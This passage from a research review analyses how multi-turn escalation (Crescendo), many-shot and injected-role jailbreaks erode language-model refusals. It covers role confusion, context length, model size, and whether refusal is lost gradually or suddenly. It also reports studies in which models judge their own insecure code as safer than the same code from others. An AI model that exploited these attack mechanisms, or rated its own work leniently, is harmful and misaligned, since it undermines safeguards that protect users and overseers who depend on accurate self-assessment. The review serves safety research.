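A harmless conversation reduces the gap by 2, and escalation reduces it by another 2. Without the middle row, escalation would seem responsible for the whole drop of 4. If refitted directions give a gap of about 6 in all three rows on new conversations, and a classifier trained on the text alone can't separate the cases as well, then the model still represents the harm as distinctly as before, and only the direction has changed.

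## Does it matter who seems to have written the earlier turns?

The same harmful answer can enter a conversation's history in three ways. The model may have written it, as in an escalation jailbreak. An attacker may have written it and placed it in the assistant's turn, between the role tokens that normally mark the model's own words. Or it may appear inside a user message, where the role tokens attribute the whole message to the user.

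Researchers disagree about whether it matters who seems to have written the earlier turns. Some think a model that has complied is more likely to comply again because it represents the earlier answer as its own. Others think only the content matters, so a passage about making a weapon has the same effect whoever wrote it.

Some of the six views depend on whether it matters who seems to have written the earlier turns. If compliant answers act as evidence about the speaker, they should affect the model's output mainly when the model attributes them to the assistant, whose next words it has to predict. If a long text works only by diluting attention, it makes no difference who seems to have written it.

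### The whole conversation in one user message

Bullwinkel and colleagues merged everything before the final answer in each of their five Crescendo conversations into a single user message. The model had written the earlier answers in both versions, so this changed the role tokens but not the author. The probes classified nearly the same share of the final answer's tokens as harmful. When the researchers let the circuit-breaker model write its own reply to the merged message, it complied in four cases and refused in the one about converting a firearm. They concluded that models don't privilege assistant messages over user messages with the same content.

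Husieva and Alvarez also merged conversations into one message, but found that their harmfulness directions then generally separated harmful conversations from harmless ones less well, as measured by AUROC.

The results may differ partly because Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the final answer, while Husieva and Alvarez measured the end of the user's message. The answer had the same words and stayed in an assistant turn in both versions. Its tokens can also attend to earlier parts of the answer, so the format of the prompt may matter less by then.

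The scoring also differs, because the probes apply a fixed threshold and AUROC doesn't. A merger could therefore lower the AUROC without changing the share of tokens that a probe classifies as harmful.

The lower AUROC doesn't establish that the apparent author matters, because merging a conversation also removes the tokens that open and close each turn. Zhao and colleagues found that deleting such tokens after a single request made refusals less common. The model may use these tokens to gather information about the preceding message. A better test would keep the text and turn boundaries the same and change only the role named at each boundary. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) uses this design to study when models point out errors.

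### The apparent speaker without role tokens

Removing the role tokens may not change who seems to be speaking. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes to identify the speaker from a model's activations. Role tokens and writing style go together in ordinary conversations, so a probe trained on such conversations could learn either. The researchers instead used web text, wrapping each passage in the tokens for every role in turn, such as user, assistant and tool. Since the passages were the same for every role, the probes could learn only the effect of the tokens.

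They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes, which the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had helped to write. With the correct role tokens, the probes gave the assistant's text an average 96% probability of being the assistant's. The probability was 92% both without any role tokens and when the researchers put the whole conversation inside one user message. In the single user message, the probes gave the assistant's text only a 1% probability of being the user's.

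The result also held in a larger test with 200 conversations and four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. The researchers labelled all the text as the output of a tool, such as a web page, but the probes still gave the assistant's text an 85% to 98% probability of being the assistant's. In these models, style seems to outweigh the role tokens.

The single-message experiment may therefore not distinguish the commitment position from the content position. If Llama 3 8B works in the same way, it still represented the earlier answers as the assistant's after Bullwinkel and colleagues merged the conversation into one message, so both positions would predict unchanged readings. However, Ye and colleagues didn't test Llama 3 8B, and the four models they tested are larger.

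Role tokens may matter more in some models than in others. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) looked for an internal marker that distinguishes a model's own messages from those of the user and the system, and found one in 13 of 25 models. Installing the marker in a user message made a model claim to have written that message. The other 12 models lacked it, so a finding about apparent authorship in one model may not apply to another.

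These results also help explain why spoofing works. A service can strip real role tokens from user input, but text written in the style of an assistant's reply is harder to remove. Ye and colleagues examined 1,000 attempts to hijack AI agents through text in web pages. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the injected command had the lowest probe scores for the user role, and 70% of the time when it had the highest. This is a correlation across attempts with different wording, which could affect success in other ways.

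Ye and colleagues suggest that the same confusion might contribute to many-shot jailbreaks. In their tests, the probe's reading rose gradually over the course of text that imitated the model's reasoning. The hundreds of invented answers in a many-shot prompt would give the reading more time to rise, but they didn't test this.

### Hiding the earlier answers

In their other experiment on this question, Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the conversation in its normal format but blocked attention between the final answer and the model's earlier answers. In some conversations, including one about making methamphetamine, the probes then classified more of the final answer as harmful, so the earlier answers had evidently helped to make it look harmless. In others, the share classified as harmful hardly changed, and the researchers suspect the user's messages were the main influence.

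Masking an earlier answer hides both its content and who seems to have written it, so both positions can explain a rise. A small change is also hard to interpret, because information from the masked answer can reach the final answer indirectly. In a normal conversation, the tokens of the user's second message attend to the model's first answer. If the mask applies only to the final answer's tokens, they can still pick up some of the hidden content from the user's later messages.

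Some of those messages also make little sense alone. In the firearm conversation, the user asks the model to expand on two numbered points from its previous answer. Masking that answer removes a record of compliance, but it also makes the request meaningless. Masking user messages of the same length would at least show whether the model's answers have more influence than other text.

### A model's own words and another model's

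Many-shot jailbreaks can work even though the attacker invents all the earlier compliant answers. Answers the model actually wrote could still have a stronger effect, but only if something inside the model distinguishes its own words from someone else's.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that language models were more certain of the next token when reading their own text than when reading other models' text. They measured this with entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token and high when many tokens are plausible. Llama 3.1 70B read its own answers to 20 prompts, along with answers from four other models. Its entropy was lower on its own text, and lower still when that text was in an assistant turn. When they repeated the test with five models, each had its lowest entropy on its own text.

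The gap grew with model size, from about zero at 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion, so it may be small in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models used in most jailbreak measurements. In OLMo 3 32B, supervised fine-tuning produced the effect only in assistant turns, and later training extended it to user messages and text without any template. Whether moving an answer into a user message makes a difference may therefore depend on how the developer trained the model.

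G. and Lindsey also kept the format fixed and replaced the model's answers in a conversation with those of a small Qwen model. The directions along which the activations tracked uncertainty were then almost perpendicular to the original ones. So the model's internal state differs between real and invented assistant turns. However, all the text was harmless, and not every property depends on this difference. Lampinen and colleagues found that a replayed conversation shifted factuality in much the same way as a live one.

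A model that can detect an invented turn may not do so unless someone asks. G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B to answer a question and then report whether someone had inserted the opening of its answer. They replaced the information it had stored about the question with information from a different question, for example swapping an open question about food for one about haggis. In all eight topics, this could make the model wrongly report its own answer as inserted. It worked even when they made the swap after the answer was complete. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with the question only when it is about to give a verdict.

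### Does having said something change later behaviour?

The best evidence for the commitment position comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which had models rate the safety or correctness of an action, such as a change to a program. The action appeared either in a user message in a new conversation or in an earlier assistant turn, as the model's own. Models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in the assistant turn. In one setting, this made them five times more likely to approve insecure code.

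The researchers varied both who had actually written the action and where it appeared. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a user message, its ratings separated working code from faulty code with an AUROC of 0.99. When the same code appeared in an earlier assistant turn, the AUROC fell to 0.92. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the same assistant-turn format and still reached 0.99. Across the coding tests, the bias was strongest when a model had written the code itself and often disappeared when another model had written it. However, some models were also biased towards harmful computer actions they hadn't produced.

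Telling a model that it or another model had written a piece of insecure code usually changed the rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias therefore depends on cues in the conversation and the text rather than on an explicit claim about who wrote the code. This fits G. and Lindsey's finding that a model's own text and the assistant format each have an effect.

Khullar and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, and rating an action leniently is different from complying with the next harmful request. The new conversation also left out the events that had led to the action, but that alone can't explain the bias, because the bias should then have been just as strong for other models' code.

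In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), however, all nine models tested complied less often with a request that models sometimes refuse if they had first answered a harmless question. Helping once therefore doesn't generally commit a model to helping again. Refusing didn't simply commit the models to further refusals either, because all nine complied more often after refusing a related request than after refusing an unrelated one. But answering a harmless question doesn't show any willingness to do harm, so the first result is weak evidence about the effect of earlier harmful answers.

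*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) examined harmful answers in conversations of up to 101 messages. It found that models became much more likely to comply as a simulated user kept pressing them. The paper suggests that a model's earlier unsafe answers may reinforce the trend, even when the user's later messages are less openly hostile. The study didn't separate this effect from the effect of the user's earlier messages, which also stay in the context.

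Compliance at one turn can predict compliance at the next even when the earlier answer has no influence on the later one. Suppose half the goals are easy, and at every turn a model complies with easy goals 80% of the time and hard goals 10% of the time, whatever it answered before. Among conversations in which it complied at the first turn, 89% have easy goals, so it complies at the second turn 72% of the time. Among those in which it first refused, only 18% have easy goals, so it complies at the second turn 23% of the time. The rate is about three times as high after compliance only because more of those conversations have easy goals.

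### Systems that let users supply the history

Some services store each conversation on their own servers. Others require developers to send the entire history, including the assistant's turns, with every request, and some applications let users edit the model's replies. Developers or users can then supply answers that the model never gave.

If the commitment position is right, a service could reduce this risk by verifying that the model wrote every assistant turn, for example by keeping its own copy of the history. This wouldn't stop Crescendo, because the model did write those answers. It also wouldn't stop someone from pasting the conversation into a user message, which still worked in four of Bullwinkel and colleagues' five cases. A service that screens for harm therefore still has reason to check the content of the whole history, regardless of the role tokens.

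The question also affects safety testing, because researchers often replay recorded conversations instead of running live ones, which are slower and hard to repeat. If models are more lenient towards their own words, replaying another model's answers could make a system look safer than it is. Khullar and colleagues warn of the same problem in models that monitor themselves. Until someone tests whether it also occurs with jailbreaks, a failed replayed attack is weak evidence that a live one would fail.

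### An experiment to separate the positions

No published study appears to compare a model's own harmful answers with another model's under otherwise equal conditions. The difficulty is that two models write different words, so one set of answers might simply be more persuasive. The solution is to have two models each read both sets. Suppose both then receive the same final request, with these rates of compliance:

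| Earlier answers | Model A complies | Model B complies |
|---|---|---|
| Written by A | 60% | 45% |
| Written by B | 50% | 65% |

The models comply 62.5% of the time on average after their own answers and 47.5% after the other model's. Both models read both sets of answers, so the 15-point difference can't come from A's answers being more persuasive or from B being more compliant overall. The content position predicts a difference of about zero. The researchers should keep the user's messages the same and match the two sets of answers for length and amount of harmful detail.

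This measures the effect of the true author. To measure the effect of the apparent author, the researchers would place each set of answers in assistant turns and then in user turns, keeping the boundaries the same. They would also use role probes to check that changing the label changed the apparent speaker, because if Ye and colleagues are right, it often doesn't.

In that case, the researchers could alter the activations directly. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* describes how to install a marker of authorship in a user message. The same method could remove the marker from a model's earlier harmful answers, or add it to invented ones, without changing the text. If the commitment position is right, removing the marker should make the model refuse the final request more often, and adding it should make the model comply more often. If neither change had any effect in models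 where the marker controls claims of authorship, the content position would be much more likely. Making the same changes to harmless earlier answers would show whether the marker affects refusal in general.

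## Is it the content or the length of the context, and why does model size matter?

Each harmful example in a many-shot prompt also makes the prompt longer, so a rising success rate could come from the content or the length. If the examples act as evidence about the speaker, harmful ones should help the attack, while harmless ones should have no effect or hinder it. The view that the examples work like fine-tuning predicts much the same, because harmless text such as essays shouldn't change a model the way training on harmful answers does. If the cause is thinly spread attention, refusal should weaken as the prompt gets longer, whatever text is added.

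### Replacing the harmful examples

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues compared different kinds of text at the same length. They tested six Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens. Each prompt ended with one of 50 harmful requests, chosen because models refused them without examples. The text before the request consisted of harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, a mixture of the two, one example repeated many times, essays, or lorem ipsum (meaningless placeholder text).

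The researchers concluded that length matters most and that the harmfulness and topic of the examples have little effect. Harmless examples often worked better than harmful ones on the Llama models, and plain text such as essays sometimes worked better than either. Excluding the longest prompts, the highest success rate on Llama 3.1 70B was 49% with the standard set of harmful examples, about 90% with harmless examples and 91% with essays. On Qwen 2.5 14B, however, harmful examples worked better than essays, with highest rates of 79% and 42%.

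The prompts in all these comparisons also told the model to play a role without its usual restrictions. For prompts with an ordinary instruction, the researchers report results only for harmful examples, which almost never worked except in the longest prompts. The experiment therefore shows that harmless text can strengthen another jailbreak, but not that harmless text alone can overcome refusal.

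The role instruction may also explain why, in several models, the success rate rose in fairly short prompts, fell in longer ones and sometimes rose again near the maximum length. Neither evidence from the examples nor diluted attention predicts the fall, because both effects should grow as the text gets longer. But the extra text also separates the role instruction from the request and can draw attention away from the instruction. Kenneth Li and colleagues' finding that a persona fades over a conversation fits this explanation, although Kim and colleagues didn't measure attention.

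### Different text at the same length

The best evidence that length matters comes from the longest prompts. Kim and colleagues filled the same number of tokens with 128 long harmful examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. In all three cases, the attack's success rate jumped over the last doubling of length, reaching 92%, 87% and 64% respectively on Qwen 2.5 7B, and 88%, 85% and 80% on Llama 3.1 70B. A 16-fold difference in the number of examples therefore made only a moderate difference to the success rate.

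The three prompts also contained about the same amount of harmful text, however, so this comparison can't separate length from content. The other kinds of text can, and they gave very different success rates at the maximum length:

| Text before the request | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 87% | 85% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 71% | 33% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 10% | 76% |
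| Essays | 68% | 15% |

The figures within each column differ, which suggests that length isn't all that matters. Harmful examples were the most effective on both models, but the order of the other three differs between them. On Llama, meaningless questions and answers were nearly as effective as harmful ones, which is hard to explain if the examples have to teach harmful behaviour. But they had little effect on Qwen, so it doesn't seem that any long text will work either.

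Topic also seems to matter more than Kim and colleagues' conclusion suggests. When they filled the longest prompts with harmful examples from a single category, the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 43% for discrimination to 100% for criminal activity. The number of examples mattered at intermediate lengths. At one of these lengths, the success rate on the same model was 54% with many short examples and about 2% to 4% with fewer, longer ones. The researchers interpret this as a difference in when the success rate starts to fall.

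Separate tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro give little support to the idea that length alone is enough for a jailbreak. The attack success rate was about 14% with no examples and 31% with 512 different harmful ones, but only 1% with 512 repeats of the same harmful examples. Long essays also lowered it to about 1%.

### Why the studies disagree

Other studies find steadier gains from harmful examples. Anthropic saw the rate of harmful answers to misuse requests keep rising in prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens. Its results also show that length alone isn't enough. Examples of discrimination didn't work on requests involving deception, but a mixture of every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself.

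*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* reports that jailbreak success rose with the number of harmful examples in all seven models it tested, which accept both images and text. Success also rose with the share of examples that were harmful. Raising that share needn't make a prompt longer, so length is unlikely to explain the increase. The paper interprets harmless examples as evidence against the harmful behaviour. In Kim and colleagues' Llama models, harmless examples appeared to have the opposite effect.

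Safety training may account for part of this conflict. Kim and colleagues note that Llama 3.1's developers reported using fine-tuning to make it more resistant to many-shot attacks. Such training might make a model more likely to refuse after a run of harmful examples, so harmless examples would work better because they don't trigger this response. Results for Llama 3.1 8B support this explanation. Harmful examples made the base version more likely to comply and harmless ones didn't, as the first view predicts. The instruction-tuned version was less vulnerable to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones.

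The source of the examples could also matter. Anthropic generated its examples with a model that had no harmlessness training, while Kim and colleagues took most of theirs from public datasets. They suggest that the attack may depend on showing the model harmful material it hasn't seen before. If so, public examples would have less effect than new ones, and testing with them would make content seem less important than it is.

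The studies also measure different things. Kim and colleagues had the model always choose the most likely next token, so a harmful answer could become much more probable without ever appearing, as long as a refusal remained more likely. In Llama 3.1 8B, the log-probability of harmful answers rose steadily with more examples while the success rate stayed near zero. That is compatible with Anthropic's power law, but Kim and colleagues object that log-probabilities tend to rise in longer contexts anyway. Measuring the same harmful answers after harmless examples would show how much of the rise comes from length.

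Their judge, GPT-4o, could introduce the opposite error. It had to decide whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, and its instructions described acceptance as a strong sign of harm. It might therefore count a confused reply to a very long prompt as a success because the reply contains no refusal. The researchers report that the judge was 96% accurate, but they tested it on question-and-answer pairs from existing datasets, which may contain few confused replies. Anthropic also used a refusal classifier, but it separately measured the log-probabilities of particular harmful answers, which garbled text can't improve.

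These choices can greatly change the result. When Kim and colleagues used harmful examples with an ordinary instruction on Llama 3.1 8B, their success rate didn't exceed 2% at any length. Chen and colleagues reported rates as high as 63.5% on the same model with far fewer examples. The two studies used different requests, and Kim and colleagues deliberately kept only clear-cut ones.

### Do larger models learn faster from the examples?

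Anthropic tested models of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining, and fitted a separate power law to each. Larger models generally needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful answer, and their power laws had larger exponents. Anthropic's explanation is that larger models tend to be better at in-context learning, which the attack relies on.

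Suppose the negative log-probability of a harmful answer is $8n^{-0.5}$ in a small model and $8n^{-0.6}$ in a large one, where $n$ is the number of examples. Both start at 8 with one example. The small model needs 64 examples to reach 1 and 256 to reach 0.5, while the large one needs 32 and about 102. Each doubling of the number of examples lowers the value by a larger fraction in the large model, so the relative gap between the models widens as the attack gets longer.

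This result fits the first two views, since a better learner should get more from the same examples. Samanta and colleagues likewise found that larger models accumulate evidence better over several turns. Diluted attention doesn't obviously explain the result, because attention weights add up to 1 in a model of any size. Lampinen and colleagues saw stronger representation changes in larger Gemma models, so larger models may also adapt more to conversations in general.

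However, a larger model can need fewer examples without learning faster from them. In an appendix, Anthropic's researchers studied an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters and fitted the negative log-probability with a formula that also includes the number of parameters, $N$:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(n,N) = C_n\left(1+\frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha_n} + C_N\left(1+\frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{-\alpha_N}$$

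The first term falls as the number of examples grows, with the same exponent $\alpha_n$ for every model. The second term depends only on model size and sets a floor that is lower for larger models. The other symbols are fitted constants.

In a simplified case, the small model's curve is $8n^{-0.5} + 1$ and the large model's is $8n^{-0.5} + 0.5$. Each new example lowers both curves by the same amount, but the small model needs 256 examples to reach 1.5, while the large one needs only 64.

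The formula fitted results on two standard benchmarks, TruthfulQA (which tests common misconceptions) and GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), but not on the psychopathy questions. On the two benchmarks, model size seems to change the floor rather than the speed of learning. Larger models may therefore learn some behaviours faster from examples, including some harmful ones, but this isn't a general law of in-context learning.

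### Size and newer models

Later results don't show a consistent effect of size. Kim and colleagues' longest prompts with harmful examples and an ordinary instruction succeeded 92% of the time on Qwen 2.5 7B, 22% on the 14B version and 4% on the 72B version. The Llama models showed the opposite pattern, with 0% on the 3B and 8B models and 78% on the 70B model.

This is compatible with Anthropic's explanation, because a larger model could learn faster from each example and still comply less often if its safety training makes harmful answers much less likely at the start. The models in Kim and colleagues' study may also differ in how well they handle long prompts, and a success rate combines all these effects. Fitting a curve to the log-probabilities, as Anthropic did for Claude, would separate the initial likelihood of harmful answers from the speed of learning.

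Newer training has lowered the attack's success rate more clearly than it has stopped that rate from rising with the number of examples. With 64 examples and an ordinary instruction, none of the six models Kim and colleagues tested exceeded a 2% success rate. Claude 2.0's rate was 36.7% on requests involving deception, although the requests and examples were different. But *Posterior Reweighting* finds that success still rises with the number of harmful examples in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 and Qwen3-VL models of 2 to 30 billion parameters. Those attacks can use images, so they may exploit weaknesses that text-only attacks don't.

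### Longer windows, larger models and unfamiliar lengths

A longer context window helps a many-shot attack by holding more examples. If each example takes 256 tokens, a 4,096-token window like Llama 2 70B's holds at most 16 examples, while a 131,072-token window holds 512. With the small model's curve of $8n^{-0.5}$, that increase would raise the probability of a harmful answer from 14% to 70%, even though the model learns in the same way. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) notes that researchers can use such curves to estimate how a model would respond if its window held more examples. This assumes the trend continues at untested lengths.

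Model size has an effect separate from context length, which researchers can measure by giving the same number of examples to models of different sizes with similar training. If they instead compared a small model with a short context window to a large model with a long one, the large model could look more vulnerable either because it learns more from each example or because it can fit more of them in its context.

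Safety training may also work poorly at lengths that were rare during that training. A model could then fail on a very long prompt even if it had learned nothing harmful from it. This might explain why, with harmful examples and an ordinary instruction, the last doubling of length suddenly raised the attack's success rate from 10% to 92% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 4% to 78% on Llama 3.1 70B. For the Qwen models, Kim and colleagues used YaRN, a method that rescales how a model encodes each token's position so that it can read longer texts. YaRN could have contributed to Qwen's failure, but it can't explain Llama's.

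Hadeliya and colleagues found that AI agents can lose other abilities long before their context windows are full. Two models with windows of 1 million and 2 million tokens did much worse on both harmless and harmful tasks once the context reached 100,000 or 200,000 tokens. The researchers suggest that models may be trained mostly on short sequences, which would make long tasks unfamiliar. This unfamiliarity could weaken a model's refusals, but it could equally make the model worse at carrying out a harmful request.

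GPT-4.1 nano completed the most harmful tasks when the filler was unrelated fiction, fewer when it was random tokens, and the fewest when it was descriptions of other tasks. Both GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4 Fast lost performance more slowly when the filler came before the task than after it. The researchers suggest that attention works less well when a lot of text separates the instruction from the point where the model acts on it. A many-shot prompt avoids this problem because the request comes after the examples.

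Refusal doesn't always weaken as a prompt approaches the limit of the context window. DeepSeek V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens of random text, then much more often as the text approached its limit of 128,000. In Fu and colleagues' control, most of the 15 models still responded safely to plain harmful requests in 64,000 tokens of other text, which is also evidence against a general failure. If unfamiliar lengths cause refusals to fail, they seem to do so only in some models or in even longer prompts. Repeating Kim and colleagues' longest tests with harmless text and an ordinary instruction would show whether length alone caused the jumps in Qwen and Llama.

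## Is refusal lost gradually or suddenly?

A model that refuses after 8 harmful examples and complies after 128 may have become slightly less likely to refuse with each added example. Or it may have refused equally reliably up to a certain number of examples and then stopped refusing. The same two patterns are possible over the turns of a conversation.

The same model can lose refusal gradually in its internal state and suddenly in its behaviour. If refusal depends on whether some internal quantity has passed a threshold, that quantity can change steadily while the model switches suddenly from refusing to complying.

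### A steady change with an abrupt result

The log-odds equation from the first view shows how this could work. Suppose the log odds of an unwanted behaviour are $-6 + \sqrt{N}$ after $N$ examples:

| Examples | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −3 | 5% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 81 | 3 | 95% |

Going from 9 examples to 16 adds 1 to the log odds and 7 percentage points to the probability. Going from 36 to 49 also adds 1 to the log odds, but 23 points to the probability.

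This is still fairly gradual, since it takes another 48 examples for the probability of complying to rise from 12% to 88%. The change becomes abrupt if the model always gives its most likely answer. The probability rises only from 48% after 35 examples to 52% after 37, but the model switches from always refusing to always complying.

Steering moves the midpoint. If it subtracts 2 from the log odds, they reach 0 at 64 examples instead of 36. Bigelow and colleagues give a general formula for this crossover point:

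$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $b$ is the starting log odds, $a m$ is the effect of steering, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how evidence builds up. In the example, $b = -6$, $a m = -2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so the crossover is at $8^2 = 64$. The exponent makes the crossover very sensitive to the starting point. If $\alpha$ were 0.75, the same steering would raise the crossover from $6^4 = 1{,}296$ examples to $8^4 = 4{,}096$.

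The predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured ones. This doesn't show how close the predictions were to the measured values, because predictions that were always twice the true value would have a correlation of 1. The tests also involved persona questions rather than refusals of harmful requests.

Another problem with using log odds to reconcile the two positions is that they come from the model's output. Converting any S-shaped curve of probabilities to log odds makes it straighter, whatever is happening in the earlier layers, so evidence for a steady internal change has to come from activations. The closest evidence is the ordered drift that Chen and colleagues found. But their plot doesn't show how often the model refused at each number of examples, so it can't show whether behaviour flipped while the activations drifted evenly.

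### How averages, axes and judges mislead

The average refusal rate across conversations can fall gradually even when the model stops refusing suddenly in each one. Suppose a model has ten conversations of ten turns each. It stops refusing at turn 1 in the first, at turn 2 in the second, and so on, and it never starts again. The share of conversations in which it still refuses falls by 10 percentage points each turn, from 90% after turn 1 to 0% after turn 10.

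The average refusal rate can also fall without pressure building up over the conversation. If a model has a 20% chance of giving in at each turn, regardless of what came before, and never goes back to refusing once it has given in, it will still be refusing in 80% of conversations after one turn, 64% after two and 17% after eight.

If the average safety score for a fixed set of conversations drops sharply at turn 4, many of those conversations must have dropped there. A gradual decline in the average can still hide sudden falls in individual conversations. *SafeDialBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, reports that safety scores stay level for three or four turns and then fall sharply. It calls this a "phase transition" and suggests that harmless turns gradually push the model to a threshold. But if many of the dialogues make their harmful request at about the same turn, scores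 would fall there even if the earlier turns had no effect.

A logarithmic axis can make a slow change look sudden because it gives each doubling the same width. In the worked example, the probability rises from 41% after 32 examples to 88% after 64. This looks like a jump on such an axis, but the average rise is about 1.5 percentage points per example. Bigelow and colleagues note that learning curves look sudden when plotted this way.

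The choice of axis also affects how internal measurements appear to change. As the number of examples $N$ doubles from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, $\sqrt{N}$ rises by about 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2. With these steps evenly spaced on the axis, the growth appears to accelerate, even though each example adds less than the one before. Chen and colleagues describe their drift as "near-linear", but they also doubled the number of examples at each step.

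Judges that answer only yes or no can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a model's answers over five turns contain 10%, 30%, 45%, 55% and 70% of the harmful details someone asked for. A judge with a threshold of 50% will label the first three safe and the last two unsafe. Scoring rules that don't count partial answers as compliance can also hide gradual change. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* counts an answer as compliance only if two judges both label it "complied", so a model that moved from refusals to partial answers would appear unchanged. This is one reason the study repeats its comparisons under four other rules.

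The probes that Bullwinkel and colleagues used also apply a threshold to each token. If many tokens score just above it, a small shift in the activations can reclassify them all at once. This could explain some of the sharp fall in harmfulness readings when the researchers added a second turn.

### Does each turn build on the last?

Pressure may accumulate over a conversation, with each turn pushing the model further from refusal and the effect lasting. The model may instead reset, so that its state depends mainly on the latest message. It can still attend to the whole conversation when it replies, but the earlier turns have little influence.

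There are also cases in between. Suppose a model keeps a fixed fraction of its previous displacement from refusal at each turn, and the user pushes by 1 for four turns and then stops:

| Fraction kept | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (accumulation) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Half | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| None (reset) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

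If the model keeps half its displacement each turn, constant pressure would never push the displacement above 2. The model would cross a threshold of 1.8 at turn 4 but never reach one of 3. *Drift No More?* (2025) similarly models drift as a random process that stays within bounds. However, it studies how models lose track of information in a conversation, which it distinguishes from departures from a model's intended values.

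The drift that Chen and colleagues found supports accumulation, but only within one prompt. The best evidence for accumulation across turns comes from *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. In that study, three open-weight models of 3 to 26 billion parameters talked with a simulated user who persistently pursued one of two harmful goals. The share of safe answers fell from 85% to 100% at the first reply to 38% to 61% by the 11th message and 15% to 44% by the 101st. Meanwhile, the classifier that rated the answers rated the user's messages as safer over time. If each reply depended only on the latest message, the answers should have become safer too. According to the study, though, a message can look harmless and still pursue the harmful goal, as a request to continue would.

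The best evidence for a reset comes from Lu and colleagues, who found that the user's latest message predicts a model's position on the Assistant Axis much better than it predicts the change in position since the previous turn. This result avoids the averaging problem because they analysed individual messages. The problem still affects their plotted trajectories, where each point averages only the conversations that lasted that long, so the mix of conversations can change along the curve.

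Bullwinkel and colleagues found that earlier turns changed how the model represented the same final answer, which is evidence against a complete reset. Adding just one turn usually produced most of the change, so the result doesn't fit slow accumulation well either, although the experiment doesn't follow a conversation as it develops.

These studies measured different properties, which could change differently within the same model. For example, the model's character might change with the latest message while evidence in favour of complying kept building up.

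### Following single conversations

Researchers could test whether refusal fades gradually within one conversation by stopping it after each turn, generating the next reply many times and counting the refusals. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses this method on the reasoning that some models write before they answer. It cuts the reasoning off after each sentence, has the model complete it ten times and scores the results. With ten completions, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 points, so the method can detect a change from 10% to 90% but not one from 40% to 50%.

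*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied survival analysis, a set of methods for studying the time until an event, to 36,951 turns from nine models. In each conversation, the model first answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight attempts to change its answer. The event was the first wrong answer, so the study concerns giving in to pressure rather than losing refusal.

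An abrupt change in meaning between consecutive user messages sharply raised the estimated hazard, which is the risk of failure at a given turn for a conversation that hasn't yet failed. A larger total change over the conversation appeared to lower the hazard. The first result suggests that single messages can cause failures. However, the messages came from eight templates, so a large change may simply reflect a switch to a more persuasive template.

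The second result is less secure. Some of the statistical models use a single summary of each conversation, and a conversation has to last a while to accumulate much change. Long survival could therefore cause high total change, rather than high total change causing long survival. The paper also describes its high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most total change, which is hard to reconcile with total change being protective.

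*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) found a sudden drop in one model's adherence to set constraints during a harmless task, developing ideas. When the user applied pressure, 88% of the fall in Gemini Flash-Lite's adherence between turns 1 and 5 happened at turn 2. The share of its 38 runs with low adherence rose from 42.1% at turn 1 to 78.9% at turn 2, then only to 86.8% by turn 5. GPT-5.4's adherence didn't fall in the same way. Because Flash-Lite's sudden drop appears in an average, many of its runs must have changed at the same turn.

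The models could still state the constraints correctly after every turn, so forgetting doesn't explain why they broke them. The ideas also became more complex under pressure. Their complexity jumped at turn 2 and then rose more slowly, so a single conversation can contain both sudden and gradual change.

The study of 101-message conversations includes 2,500 long conversations for each model and goal, but it reports only averages at each depth. A safe-response rate of 15% could mean that 85% of the conversations had failed permanently, or that every conversation still produced an occasional safe answer. Measuring the time to the first unsafe answer and any recovery afterwards, as the paper recommends, would distinguish these cases.

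### Recovery and the path back

Many experiments can't show recovery because they stop when the model first fails. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) tests whether chatbots overstep their limits in mental-health conversations, and it ends each conversation at the first breach or after 20 turns. Breaches typically came late, but the scripted user also applied more pressure in later turns.

Lu and colleagues' information-broker case does show some recovery, because a run of ordinary questions brought refusal back in half of the runs.

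Refusals don't always last either. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that some models refused at the first turn and complied at the second. But *Door-in-the-Face* cites a 2025 study by Singhania and colleagues in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the first response was a refusal, though harder goals could explain both the first refusal and the later ones.

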